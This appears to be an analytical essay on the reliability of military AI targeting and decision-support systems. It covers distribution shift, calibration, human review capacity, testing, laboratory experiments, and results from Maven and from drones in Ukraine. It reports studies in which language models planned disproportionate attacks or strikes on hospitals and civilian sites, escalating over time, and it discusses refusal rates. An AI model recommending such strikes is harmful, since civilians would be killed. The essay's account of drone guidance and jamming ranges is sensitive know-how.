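Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) points out that this difference grows as a conflict goes on, for example when an army changes its uniforms. A model that learned to tell soldiers apart by the old uniforms may then confuse the two sides.

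Vehicles change too. A tank that has lost its turret or carries a home-made cage against drones has a different outline from the tank in the training pictures. Snow covers edges and changes the background, and smoke hides part of the vehicle. These changes often cause false negatives. Decoys are more likely to cause false positives, because the enemy builds them to have the features the model uses to identify targets. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of target recognition by radar, adds electronic jamming to the conditions that a recogniser must withstand.

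A model can also learn to rely on the wrong cues from the start. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. It identified 96.8 per cent of vehicles correctly in the scenes it had trained on and 22.8 per cent in new scenes, partly because it had learned to use the ground around the vehicles. When Shaya trained and tested the network on images with the surroundings blanked out, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8 per cent. An ordinary test would not reveal this problem if its images came from the same scenes as the training images, because the ground in those scenes does help to predict the vehicle.

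### Confidence can stay high

Models often fail to become less confident when they encounter something unfamiliar. Many classifiers turn raw scores into percentages that add up to 100 across the classes they were trained to recognise. Suppose a model has only two classes, "tank" and "truck", and gives an object a raw score of 6 for "tank" and 1 for "truck". The usual formula turns this into 99.3 per cent for "tank". A farm trailer hung with heated panels can get the same figure if it resembles a tank much more than a truck, because "neither" is not one of the model's possible outputs.

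Shaya's network made errors of this kind. In one experiment, its training images showed 30 types of vehicle from a steep angle and ten others only from a shallow one. When tested on steep-angle images of those ten, it labelled about 90 per cent of the images as one of the other 30 types.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 900 of every 1,000 labels it gives with 90 per cent confidence are right. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) describes how models often lose this calibration on data that differ from their training data and become dangerously overconfident. In snow, perhaps only 600 of the 1,000 labels would be right while the screen still showed 90 per cent. An operator who attacks only at 90 per cent or above could then not rely on that rule to prevent mistaken attacks.

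A change in the base rate has the same effect, even if every vehicle looks just as it did in training. A recogniser calibrated where one object in five is a target might show 83 per cent confidence that an object is a target. On the quiet road the correct figure is 16 per cent, but the recogniser will still show 83 per cent unless someone adjusts it for the lower base rate.

Engineers can recalibrate a model for new conditions so that its confidence scores better match how often it is right, but this does not restore its accuracy. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites tests in which recalibration improved a detector's confidence scores in fog, though the fog still made it worse at locating objects. Recalibration still helps operators, because a realistic confidence score of 60 per cent is far more useful to them than an inflated score of 90 per cent.

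### When every copy makes the same mistake

Suppose 1,000 drones each have a 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target on a given day. If their errors are independent, about ten drones will fail each day, and commanders can plan for that. If all the drones use the same model and the error comes from something they all see, such as the first snow, the average may still be ten a day, but all 1,000 could fail on one day in a hundred and none on the other 99. A short trial would most likely include only days without a failure.

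Richard and colleagues recommend buying from several suppliers so that a fleet doesn't depend on one or two underlying models. This helps only if the models really differ. Two companies that train on the same pictures of tanks may produce models with the same blind spot.

Human review has a similar weakness. On the quiet road, the recogniser with 95 per cent accuracy produces 95 right labels and 495 wrong ones, so about 16 per cent of its labels are right. Suppose a reviewer approves all the right ones. With a second source, such as a fresh picture from another angle, the reviewer might catch 90 per cent of the wrong ones, and about 66 per cent of the approved targets would be real. A reviewer who has only the blurred image that the software misclassified might catch 20 per cent of the wrong ones, and only about 19 per cent of the approved targets would be real.

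Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it, can reduce the benefit further. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a finding that in one of the Patriot incidents, the operator approved the system's recommendation to fire without independently scrutinizing the available information. In the other, the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so its crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace that might have exposed the error.

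### Minutes per target

Reviewers also need time to check each target. In a hypothetical headquarters, ten reviewers each work eight hours a day, or 4,800 minutes in total. With 80 proposed targets a day, they can spend an hour on each. If new software raises the number to 400, they have 12 minutes for each, and at 1,600 they have three. If a proper check against a second source takes 20 minutes, they can do 240 a day, or 15 per cent of the 1,600. The other targets must wait, go unreviewed or get only a brief look.

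Officers have the least time to check each recommendation when the fighting is heaviest. Richard and colleagues observe that the system's output, not the size of the staff, then determines how much each officer has to monitor. They suggest recording how often officers reject a recommendation and why. A rejection rate near zero could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is really checking, and the reasons for the few rejections would help show which.

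An army could hire more reviewers or limit the software to the 240 proposals a day that its current reviewers can check. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders decide in advance what an autonomous system may do, because training can speed up a soldier's reflexes but not careful deliberation. They would first study the system's behaviour in simulations, exercises and trials, slowing down fast decisions so that people could follow them. Devitt models this on the advance directive, in which patients specify their medical care before they become too ill to choose. The approach makes good sense for a ship's defences against missiles, where nobody could deliberate in time. It is weaker for a weeks-long hunt for vehicles, because the commander's instructions can go out of date just as the model's training data can.

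### Testing under these limits

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) quotes an earlier study that called conventional testing "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts". Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that these practices cannot support broad claims about how AI agents will behave in command and control, though narrower claims can still be defended. This is relevant to Agent Network, the Pentagon's project for AI agents in battle management, which it launched in June 2026 with a promise of rigorous testing. The review does not cover target recognisers, but several of its proposals would suit them too.

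One option is to approve a system only for defined operating conditions. Makers of self-driving cars already do this by listing the roads, speeds and weather a car can handle. An army might approve a drone only for daylight, clear air, bare ground and an area that civilians have left. Testers then have far fewer combinations of conditions to cover, and the absence of civilians keeps the number of non-targets low. Richard and colleagues warn that military conditions are harder to specify than driving conditions because an adversary is trying to disrupt them.

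The drone must also detect when it has left those conditions, and its confidence is a poor guide. Shaya suggests a simpler check for radar images. The system can compare the angle from which it took the image with the angles in its reference library, and pass the image to an analyst whenever the gap is large. Similar checks could use visibility, the age of the scouts' report and the date of the last software test.

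Staged approval deals with the shortage of trials. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains how it can work for airliners. A new type might make only about 1,000 test flights before certification, but a successful one may go on to make 100 million flights or more. Regulators therefore need only enough evidence at first to cover a small fleet for six months. If those months pass without a failure, they provide the evidence for a larger fleet over the next six. An army could likewise start with 50 drones in one sector. But a false positive, unlike an airliner crash, can go unnoticed, so six months without a reported error are weak evidence if nobody checked for errors. An error-free summer also does not justify a larger fleet in winter, when conditions are different.

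To monitor a system after fielding, Richard and colleagues suggest keeping an unchanged copy of the approved version and regularly running it on a sample of the live data. If the two versions' outputs start to differ, the fielded one has changed. This is an easy way to detect drift in the software, but it can't detect a change in the enemy, since both versions would misidentify the same new decoy. To detect that, someone has to compare a random sample of labels with evidence from another source. The sample should include objects that the system ignored, or the check will miss false negatives. The 3/*n* rule applies here too: 60 labels without an error are only enough to conclude that the error rate among labels is probably below 5 per cent.

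Approvals can also expire. In the approach Richard and colleagues describe, a named authority would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty, and the evidence would lapse under conditions set in advance, such as a new model or a new mix of agents. They acknowledge that nobody has settled how large a change in behaviour should trigger new tests, and that many of the methods have not been tried under military conditions. Even a rough rule, such as retesting at the first snowfall, would be better than an approval that never expires.

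### The comparison with people

Supporters of military AI reasonably reply that people also do worse in smoke, at night and after two days without sleep, so software should be compared with people in the same conditions, not with a perfect recogniser. The Defense Science Board's report includes a third incident from 2003, in which the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. Software can also help people. In *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019), people who searched images for armed individuals raised fewer false alarms with a detector's help.

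If smoke reduces the recogniser's accuracy from 95 to 85 per cent and a tired crew's from 90 to 75, the recogniser is still the better choice for any single object. But it can make more errors in total if it examines more objects. Suppose one object in a hundred is a target, and the crew has time to examine 500 objects while the software examines 10,000. The crew finds about four targets and wrongly labels 124 other objects as targets. The software finds 85 targets and wrongly labels 1,485 other objects. It makes about half as many of these errors for each target found, but twelve times as many in total. Using the software would therefore endanger fewer bystanders if an army needs to destroy a fixed number of vehicles, but many more if the army attacks everything labelled as a target.

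A fair trial would show crews and software the same objects through the same smoke, with targets as rare as they are in the field. It should also test crews who use the software, since armies will often be deciding whether to give it to them.

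## Experiments on AI models and on human operators

If a drone attacks the wrong vehicle in fog, a week after a software update, investigators may never learn whether the fog, the update or a tired operator caused the error. In an experiment, researchers can worsen one condition and keep the others the same. They have recently done this with image recognisers, a simulated drone, language models and thousands of human volunteers.

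### Fog, blur and camouflage

Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, measured how fog affects software that detects small drones from the ground, as the camera of an air-defence gun might. They added ten levels of artificial fog to clear videos of drones. The drones stayed in the same places in every version, so any change in the results came from the fog. They measured performance by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when a detector finds more objects, raises fewer false alarms and locates objects more exactly.

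The score fell by 96 per cent between clear air and the thickest fog, with most of the drop in light to moderate fog. In one example image, the detector found the drone at the two lightest levels and missed it at the other eight. A tester who tries only "clear" and "foggy" conditions could therefore pass a detector that stops working in fog slightly thicker than the test used.

The score fell mainly because the detector missed drones or detected them with less confidence. These false negatives are dangerous for a gun that defends a base because the missed drones get through. The results are much less informative about whether fog makes a detector mistake birds or light aircraft for drones.

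The researchers also trained a second version on a mixture of clear and foggy images. It scored up to 0.32 higher in fog, but it still failed in the thickest fog and lost 9.1 per cent of its score in clear air. That trade-off makes sense for a base in a foggy valley but not for one in the desert.

The artificial fog may exaggerate the problem. The formula made the fog thickest in the middle of the picture, where most of the drones were because the camera operators had kept them centred. Smoke drifts in patches, so it could have a different effect. But Levy Birkental and colleagues cite reports that real fog and light rain made cameras much less effective during the drone sightings that closed London's Gatwick airport for 36 hours.

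In a 2024 study by Munir and colleagues, the best detector lost up to 51 points out of 100 in torrential rain and 77 under strong motion blur. Blur often affects cameras on fast or shaking drones, and it also makes hidden objects harder to outline. *COD10K-C* (2026), a test set of objects that blend into their surroundings, gives an example in which moderate blur may lower a model's score from 0.73 to 0.55.

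Camouflage makes recognition harder even in a sharp picture. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. They tested it on 303 pictures of vehicles under branches, nets or multi-spectral covers (which hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor). The detector did substantially worse on these, although most of the vehicles were close and clearly visible. It had trouble telling similar types apart. The types in the test included the Russian T-90 and the German Leopard 2, and an army that confuses them may attack its own side.

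The researchers had an image-editing model paint camouflage onto the training pictures. This raised the detector's score by up to 20.1 points out of 100 for vehicles under foliage and 14.4 for those under nets. The gain for multi-spectral covers was only 4.4 points, because the editing model imitated them less well, even after the researchers tuned it on 14 pairs of pictures. A drone maker could use this method to prepare a drone for familiar camouflage within days. It would help less against a new kind of cover, because image-editing models would have been trained on few pictures of it.

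The test pictures were also fairly easy, as they were mostly close-ups from the ground, while a drone at altitude sees a vehicle as a small shape from above. The detector learned only military types, so the study cannot show how often it would label a tractor under a net as a tank.

### A drone that recognised bystanders but marked targets near them

A weapon can be dangerous even if its object-recognition software labels every object correctly. In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) developed a method for scoring how well autonomous systems follow ethical and legal requirements. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded the work. To demonstrate the method, they built a program for a simulated four-rotor drone that searched an area for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and reported what it found.

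The simulation had 215 configurations, which varied the direction of the drone's approach, the amount of concealment, and the number and nearness of civilians. The paper uses light, rain, fog and altitude in a worked example of how to rate a flight's difficulty. The simulator can change the weather, but the published scores do not isolate the weather's effect.

The drone was good at classifying both enemy vehicles and civilian bystanders, and it usually accomplished its mission. But it did badly when tested on whether it held back from marking targets near civilians, even in the configurations rated as easy. Diller and colleagues conclude that it should not be deployed where civilians are likely to be present.

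The cause may be a missing rule about bystanders. The drone engaged a target once it had detected the target with enough confidence, seen it from several angles and given it the same label in consecutive frames. The paper lists no condition concerning bystanders. If the missing rule is the whole explanation, more training pictures would not help, because the drone had already recognised the civilians. A test that counted only correct labels and completed missions would have missed the fault.

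The difficulty score can also mislead officials who read it alone, because it can rise when a drone fails a check. A flight is rated only as difficult as its easiest condition, so a flight through thick fog but no rain counts as easy. If the drone fails a check, that check is left out of the difficulty score and lowers a separate pass rate instead. In the paper's own example, a drone passes every check on its first flight and scores 30. On its second flight it fails the easiest check, so its score rises to 50 while its pass rate falls to about 67 per cent.

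The demonstration covers one simple program, so it cannot show how common the fault is in military drones. Diller and colleagues add that a simulation cannot test whether a physical kill switch works or whether the drone can withstand tampering.

### Language models with missing and conflicting reports

Some decision-support systems now use language models to propose plans as well as to summarise reports. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. In each scenario, the model had to write a plan as the commander of one side. The researchers replaced the names of countries, places and weapons with general descriptions.

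The quality score is the number of points a plan earned out of ten, divided by ten. A plan could earn three points for choosing the right priority targets, three for committing suitable forces, two for timing and two for protecting its own troops. A separate compliance score is the share of legal tests that the model passed, such as whether it avoided attacking a hospital. The two scores can differ widely. For example, a plan that picks every priority target could earn all three points for target selection even if it also destroys a school.

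Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average quality score, 0.84, when given all the information. Li and colleagues then deleted sentences from the scenarios. The score fell to 0.82 with 20 per cent of the information missing, 0.74 with 40 per cent and 0.52 with 60 per cent. In another version, they replaced facts with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. The score was 0.48 when 40 per cent of the intelligence conflicted, compared with 0.74 when the same share was missing. This larger drop is a reason to test systems against deception as well as jamming.

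The models did not generally become more cautious or ask for clarification. When details of terrain and nearby civilians were missing but troop numbers remained, they often based the plan on a simple comparison of those numbers. When two reports disagreed, they tended to follow one and ignore the other. An officer who read only the finished plan might not realise that the reports had disagreed.

Part of the decline was unavoidable, however, because nobody can reliably pick the right targets from a report that no longer mentions them. A human commander would lose points too, but Li and colleagues did not give the shortened scenarios to officers, so the experiment cannot show whether the models coped worse than people would. The scoring also has no separate item for waiting for a second report, which would often be the best decision.

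### Legal violations, compression and reasoning

With full information, Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92 per cent of the tests. The other two large commercial models, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 88.5 and 85 per cent, and three large open models scored between 76 and 82 per cent. Three small models, which can run on a laptop without a network connection, scored between 31 and 38.5 per cent. Disproportionate force accounted for 38 per cent of all the models' violations, and attacks on protected sites for 27 per cent. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that the law protects them.

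Small models are useful to armies because jamming can cut off a large one that runs in a distant data centre. Engineers often compress a model to fit it onto a small device, storing its numbers less precisely. Li and colleagues compared the usual 16-bit versions of the small models with 4-bit ones.

| Model | Plan quality, 16-bit | Plan quality, 4-bit | Legal compliance, 16-bit | Legal compliance, 4-bit |
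|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.22 | 0.12 | 35% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.19 | 0.15 | 38.5% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.17 | 0.10 | 31% | 7.5% |

Compliance fell proportionally more than quality in all three. Testers who approve a full model therefore cannot assume that its compressed version is equally safe, even if the plans read much the same. The compressed models were also still too slow, taking 17 to 20 seconds on average and finishing within the researchers' five-second limit in fewer than 15 per cent of scenarios.

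The compliance score counts lawful recommendations, so a confused answer with no usable plan may also count as a failure. A score of 7.5 per cent therefore does not necessarily mean that the model recommended unlawful attacks in all the other cases. A confused answer would be useless to a commander but less dangerous than a clear recommendation to bomb a hospital.

Explicit reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it answers, helped a little. Among the five models that offered it, compliance rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points and plan quality by 0.02. Claude Opus 4.6's failure rate fell by almost a third, from 8 to 5.5 per cent. Reasoning works partly because the model writes down the legal limits before it chooses a target. Li and colleagues suggest a simpler version, an instruction to list three legal constraints first, but their published results cover only the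 models' full reasoning modes.

Refusal rates were a poor guide to safety. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 per cent of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1 per cent, yet Claude complied with the law more often. The commercial models refused all the scenarios from the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet region. Although the researchers had removed the names, the models could apparently still tell which war some of the scenarios came from, so they may also have remembered how some of the battles ended. The researchers screened for memorised scenarios, but their more sensitive check worked only on the open models.

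The scoring is also open to doubt, because the three language models that acted as judges were among the nine models being tested. Li and colleagues compared five possible judges with human experts on 27 scenarios. The models agreed with the experts 89 per cent of the time on average when given a checklist written by specialists in military law, and 71 per cent without it. An error rate of about 11 per cent cannot explain the gap between 92 and 31 per cent, but it makes the gap between 92 and 88.5 per cent hard to trust, even though a majority vote among three judges removes some mistakes.

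The test took place in January and February 2026. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones it used and may well score higher. The small models better indicate what a cheap device might run, but they were general-purpose models without military training. All nine models worked only with text. A written scenario may state that there is a hospital beside the road, but a targeting system has to identify the hospital from a blurred picture or an old map.

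### Strikes chosen from a list

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) looked at which targets language models choose when the nature of the target is already clear. Each simulation had six imaginary countries in an air conflict, all controlled by copies of the same model. In each of 14 turns, a country could take up to three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen of these were strikes: five on military targets, five on purely civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on dual-use targets, which serve both soldiers and civilians, such as a bridge or a power plant. Drinkall ran 30 simulations for each of three models.

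| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation (95% interval) | Simulations with a civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) | About two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) | About one-third | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) | About one-sixth | 14.77 |

Each simulation allowed up to 252 actions, and even LLaMA-3.1 used only about 1.4 per cent of them to strike civilian targets. But any deliberate attack on a hospital full of patients is grave, and a model that proposes one in most simulations needs close supervision. The intervals in the table are wide, and only LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 had a statistically reliable difference in their counts of civilian strikes. The models did not differ reliably in dual-use strikes, which can be lawful if the military gain justifies the expected harm to civilians.

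The models' choices also became more harmful as the conflict went on. Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use target a casualty figure based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Asking a model a single question would not reveal this increase, so a long simulation is a more relevant test for a system that helps to plan a campaign over several weeks.

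Despite the paper's title, the simulation had no fog of war, because the countries had no uncertain or false information and the list stated exactly what each target was. A strike on "civilian hospital" was therefore a bad choice rather than a misidentified target. Drinkall acknowledges that a list with so many strikes may have encouraged aggression. No human players faced the same list, so the results cannot show whether officers would have chosen better. Newer versions have since replaced all three models, so the study is more useful as a method for comparing models before an army buys one than as a forecast of what today's models would do.

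### How people respond to advice

People who use decision-support systems are supposed to catch the software's mistakes. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether people do this, using 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Volunteers looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to judge whether each was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they completed ten timed rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds for each answer. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

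Volunteers changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. How often they followed the AI depended on how much they knew about the technology. The estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more and 16 per cent for those with the most. A short introductory course might therefore make operators trust a system too much, but this is untested because the study included no training.

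Participants' confidence in their own skill also affected how often they changed their answers after advice from an AI. Those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect practice scores. The rate was about three and a half percentage points higher in harder rounds. These rounds gave participants less time and also hid more of the aircraft, so it is impossible to tell how much of the increase came from haste.

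Volunteers followed a human analyst more often than an AI when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but followed the AI more often when the adviser was described as still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer, including corrections of wrong answers after good advice, which decision-support systems are meant to produce. The 23 per cent therefore measures how much people relied on advice, and only part of that reliance was automation bias.

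### Cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they looked separately at wrong AI advice in the easier rounds, where volunteers could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

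Across all trials, including those in which the AI was right, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the civilians 9.0 per cent. In trials with wrong advice, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjustment for differences such as age, practice scores and knowledge of AI. The cadets also followed an adviser nearly twice as often if it was described as extensively tested, while the same description made almost no difference to the civilians. An army would want its operators to respond to testing as the cadets did, provided that the description is true.

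Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but they did not randomly assign participants to it. West Point selects its students, and the cadets were already much better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct in practice compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but this cannot account for every difference between people who choose a military academy and those who do not. The civilians also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets and before most people had used a chatbot.

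The study also examines algorithm aversion, the opposite error, in which people reject good advice from a machine. Kahn and colleagues give the USS Vincennes as an example. In their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the airliner, but the crew overrode it. They report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that training did not solve this problem.

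Those figures are probably misleading, because they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected good advice. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and about 44 per cent of all rounds came with AI advice, so counting every easier round with advice would give about 520 trials, close to the paper's total of 516. The figures for wrong advice do not have this problem, since they count only people who switched to a wrong answer.

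The task was also much simpler than targeting. The cadets were not experienced staff officers, and they faced no consequences for mistakes. The experiment could not measure errors of omission either, in which people overlook a danger because the software did not warn them. For example, a reviewer who examines only listed buildings will not notice a school next door that the software left off the map.

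### Random advice about whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, made the stakes feel higher and gave volunteers much weaker evidence to judge from. In a simulated drone operation, volunteers saw eight aerial pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to recall which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the volunteer could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded volunteers that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had introduced itself as fallible.

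In the first experiment, 135 people worked with a life-sized robot or a projection of it. When the robot disagreed with their identification, they changed it 58.3 per cent of the time. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but their final answers after a disagreement were right only 53.8 per cent of the time. In the second experiment, 423 people took part online. They changed their answers after 67.3 per cent of disagreements, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent.

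The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, a plain machine that displayed its advice in a text box persuaded people in 65.1 per cent of disagreements, compared with 67.9 per cent for the humanoid. People were more likely to give way if they thought the robot was intelligent or were unsure of their own answer. But they were less likely to give way when their first answer had been right, so they did not follow the advice blindly.

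These rates are not directly comparable with the much lower figure of 23 per cent in Horowitz and Kahn's study, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements, while Horowitz and Kahn counted all rounds with advice. The adviser in Horowitz and Kahn's study was right or wrong at random, so it would have disagreed with the volunteer about half the time. If few volunteers changed their answers when the adviser agreed with them, they gave way in roughly 45 per cent of disagreements.

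People's ability to check the advice may explain the remaining gap. The cadets could compare a wing with the guide and mostly resisted bad recommendations. Holbrook's volunteers had only a fading memory of a symbol, so the machine's advice was their only new information. The tasks and volunteers also differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it supports giving reviewers a second source of evidence.

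Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures. Targeting staff work in teams, have more than one source and usually learn something about how reliable a system is. The volunteers never found out whether they or the robot had been right. The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison, so it cannot show that people trust a machine more than they would an equally unreliable colleague.

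### Effort, training and delay

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. Targeting software that lets an officer approve a target with one click but requires a form to reject it would therefore encourage approval. Designers could avoid this fairly easily by making both decisions take equal effort. However, labelling data is dull work with low stakes, and officers may take more trouble over a strike.

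Better software may also make people check less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. An accurate system can still produce fewer wrong strikes overall, because it makes fewer mistakes for people to miss. But an army cannot assume that its reviewers will catch the same share of errors after an upgrade as before.

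The evidence that training helps is encouraging but indirect. The best-informed volunteers in the nine-country study relied least on the AI, and cadets accepted less wrong advice than civilians. To find out whether training caused these differences, an army could give half of a group of new targeting officers a course on the system's typical errors, then test the whole group on a realistic mix of right and wrong proposals.

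There is even less evidence that delay helps. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a set time before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which similar measures reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals. Holbrook and colleagues' own results give some reason to doubt that a delay would work, because their volunteers had unlimited time for their first decision and committed to an answer before hearing from the robot, yet most still gave way when it disagreed. A pause is more likely to help if the reviewer can use it to get a fresh picture or call the unit nearest to the target.

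## Results from field trials and from the war in Ukraine

Outside the laboratory, the people who count a system's successes are usually those who built it, bought it or used it in combat, and they often cannot inspect what it hit.

### Maven against human analysts

Project Maven has the longest American record of field results. In December 2017 its team sent a first algorithm to a war zone to mark objects in video from ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. A week into the combat trials, it was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which repeats a report by Defense One. But Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the project, writes that more than half of the early software's detections were wrong, and that special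 operators in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it.

The two accounts may describe different deployments, but both could be true of the same software. Suppose a video shows 100 vehicles, and the software finds 80 of them but also marks 90 rocks and shadows as vehicles. Its recall is 80 per cent, but 53 per cent of its detections are wrong. An "accuracy" figure without a definition could refer to either recall or the share of detections that are correct, and the Maven team had an obvious reason to prefer recall.

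The best-known comparison of Maven with people comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to the Kyiv Independent, soldiers identified tanks correctly 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, falling to 30 per cent in snow. Air Force Times applies the same figures to objects in general and puts Maven's rate in bad weather or poor visibility below 30 per cent. Neither account gives the number of pictures, separates missed tanks from other objects mistaken for tanks, or gives a figure for soldiers in snow. If snow also hampers people, the gap between 84 and 30 per cent overstates Maven's disadvantage. Still, the Pentagon had no reason to make its own project look bad, so the low figures are easier to believe than the early figure of 80 per cent.

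From 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to find Russian targets and passed their locations to Ukraine as "points of interest". Kraus reports that the corps sent 70 points on some days and 267 on the busiest day. These figures do not show how many of the points were real targets. One officer described a rapid rhythm of "Accept. Accept. Accept." when agreeing with the algorithm.

Comparing how often strikes with and without Maven hit the wrong target requires a record of which strikes used it. US Central Command apparently lacks one for at least some strikes. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), the command said it had "no way of knowing" whether a particular strike in Iraq in February 2024 was among 85 that an official had described as using AI.

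### A recogniser that was confidently wrong

In 2021 an Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, disclosed the results of an experiment with a different target recogniser. Engineers had trained it to find a single missile from an oblique angle, and it did that well. They then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly overhead. It was right about 25 per cent of the time while its confidence stayed at 90 per cent, according to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*.

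Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Defense One's original report, calls the change in conditions a subtle tweak. But the engineers changed both the angle and the number of missiles, so the result does not show how much the angle alone reduced the program's performance. Air Force Times later wrote that the program scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", but the figure came from a single experiment, not from combat. The two articles also disagree about whether the missiles were surface-to-surface or surface-to-air.

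More recent trials have mostly measured speed. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that in a 2025 experiment, AI wrote attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but some of the plans were not viable. Officers had to check the plans, so the time saved in practice was smaller than the 400-fold figure suggests. Recognition models have improved greatly since 2021, and Maven's probably have too. But Air Force Times was still relying on the 2024 figures in 2026, so the public cannot tell how much Maven's have improved.

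### How jamming cuts the link, and what replaces it

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones. The pilot watches live video from the drone through goggles and steers it by radio. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies. As the drone approaches the jammer, the noise drowns out the pilot's commands and the video, and the drone often crashes.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report based on dozens of interviews, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within 200 to 300 metres. A drone therefore tends to lose its link just before impact. Larger jammers cover wider areas, Ukraine's own jammers also interfere with its drones, and hills and buildings block the signal. Even a working link can lag by two or three seconds, during which a truck at 60 kilometres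 an hour moves 33 to 50 metres.

Terminal guidance makes a drone a semi-autonomous weapon by having an onboard computer control the last part of the flight. The pilot flies towards the target, places a cursor over it on the screen and flips a switch. In a module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, one algorithm then follows the target from frame to frame while another steers. A neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline as the drone gets closer. The module costs about $50 to $100.

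The pilot has to lock on before the drone enters the jammed area, so range matters. NORDA Dynamics, another Ukrainian maker, began with a module that could guide a drone for 400 metres. By summer 2025 its fifth version could guide one for 2,000 metres, according to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025). But a longer range also makes it harder to stop an attack. At 20 metres a second, a drone covers 400 metres in 20 seconds and 2,000 metres in 100. If jamming cuts the link at the start, the pilot cannot call off the attack when a civilian car pulls up beside the target 90 seconds later.

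Pilots can also avoid radio jamming by controlling the drone through a fibre-optic cable, which unspools as the drone flies and lets them keep control until impact. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) reports that both armies turned to cable-guided drones in 2024 and early 2025, partly because machine vision was not ready.

### Hit rates with and without guidance

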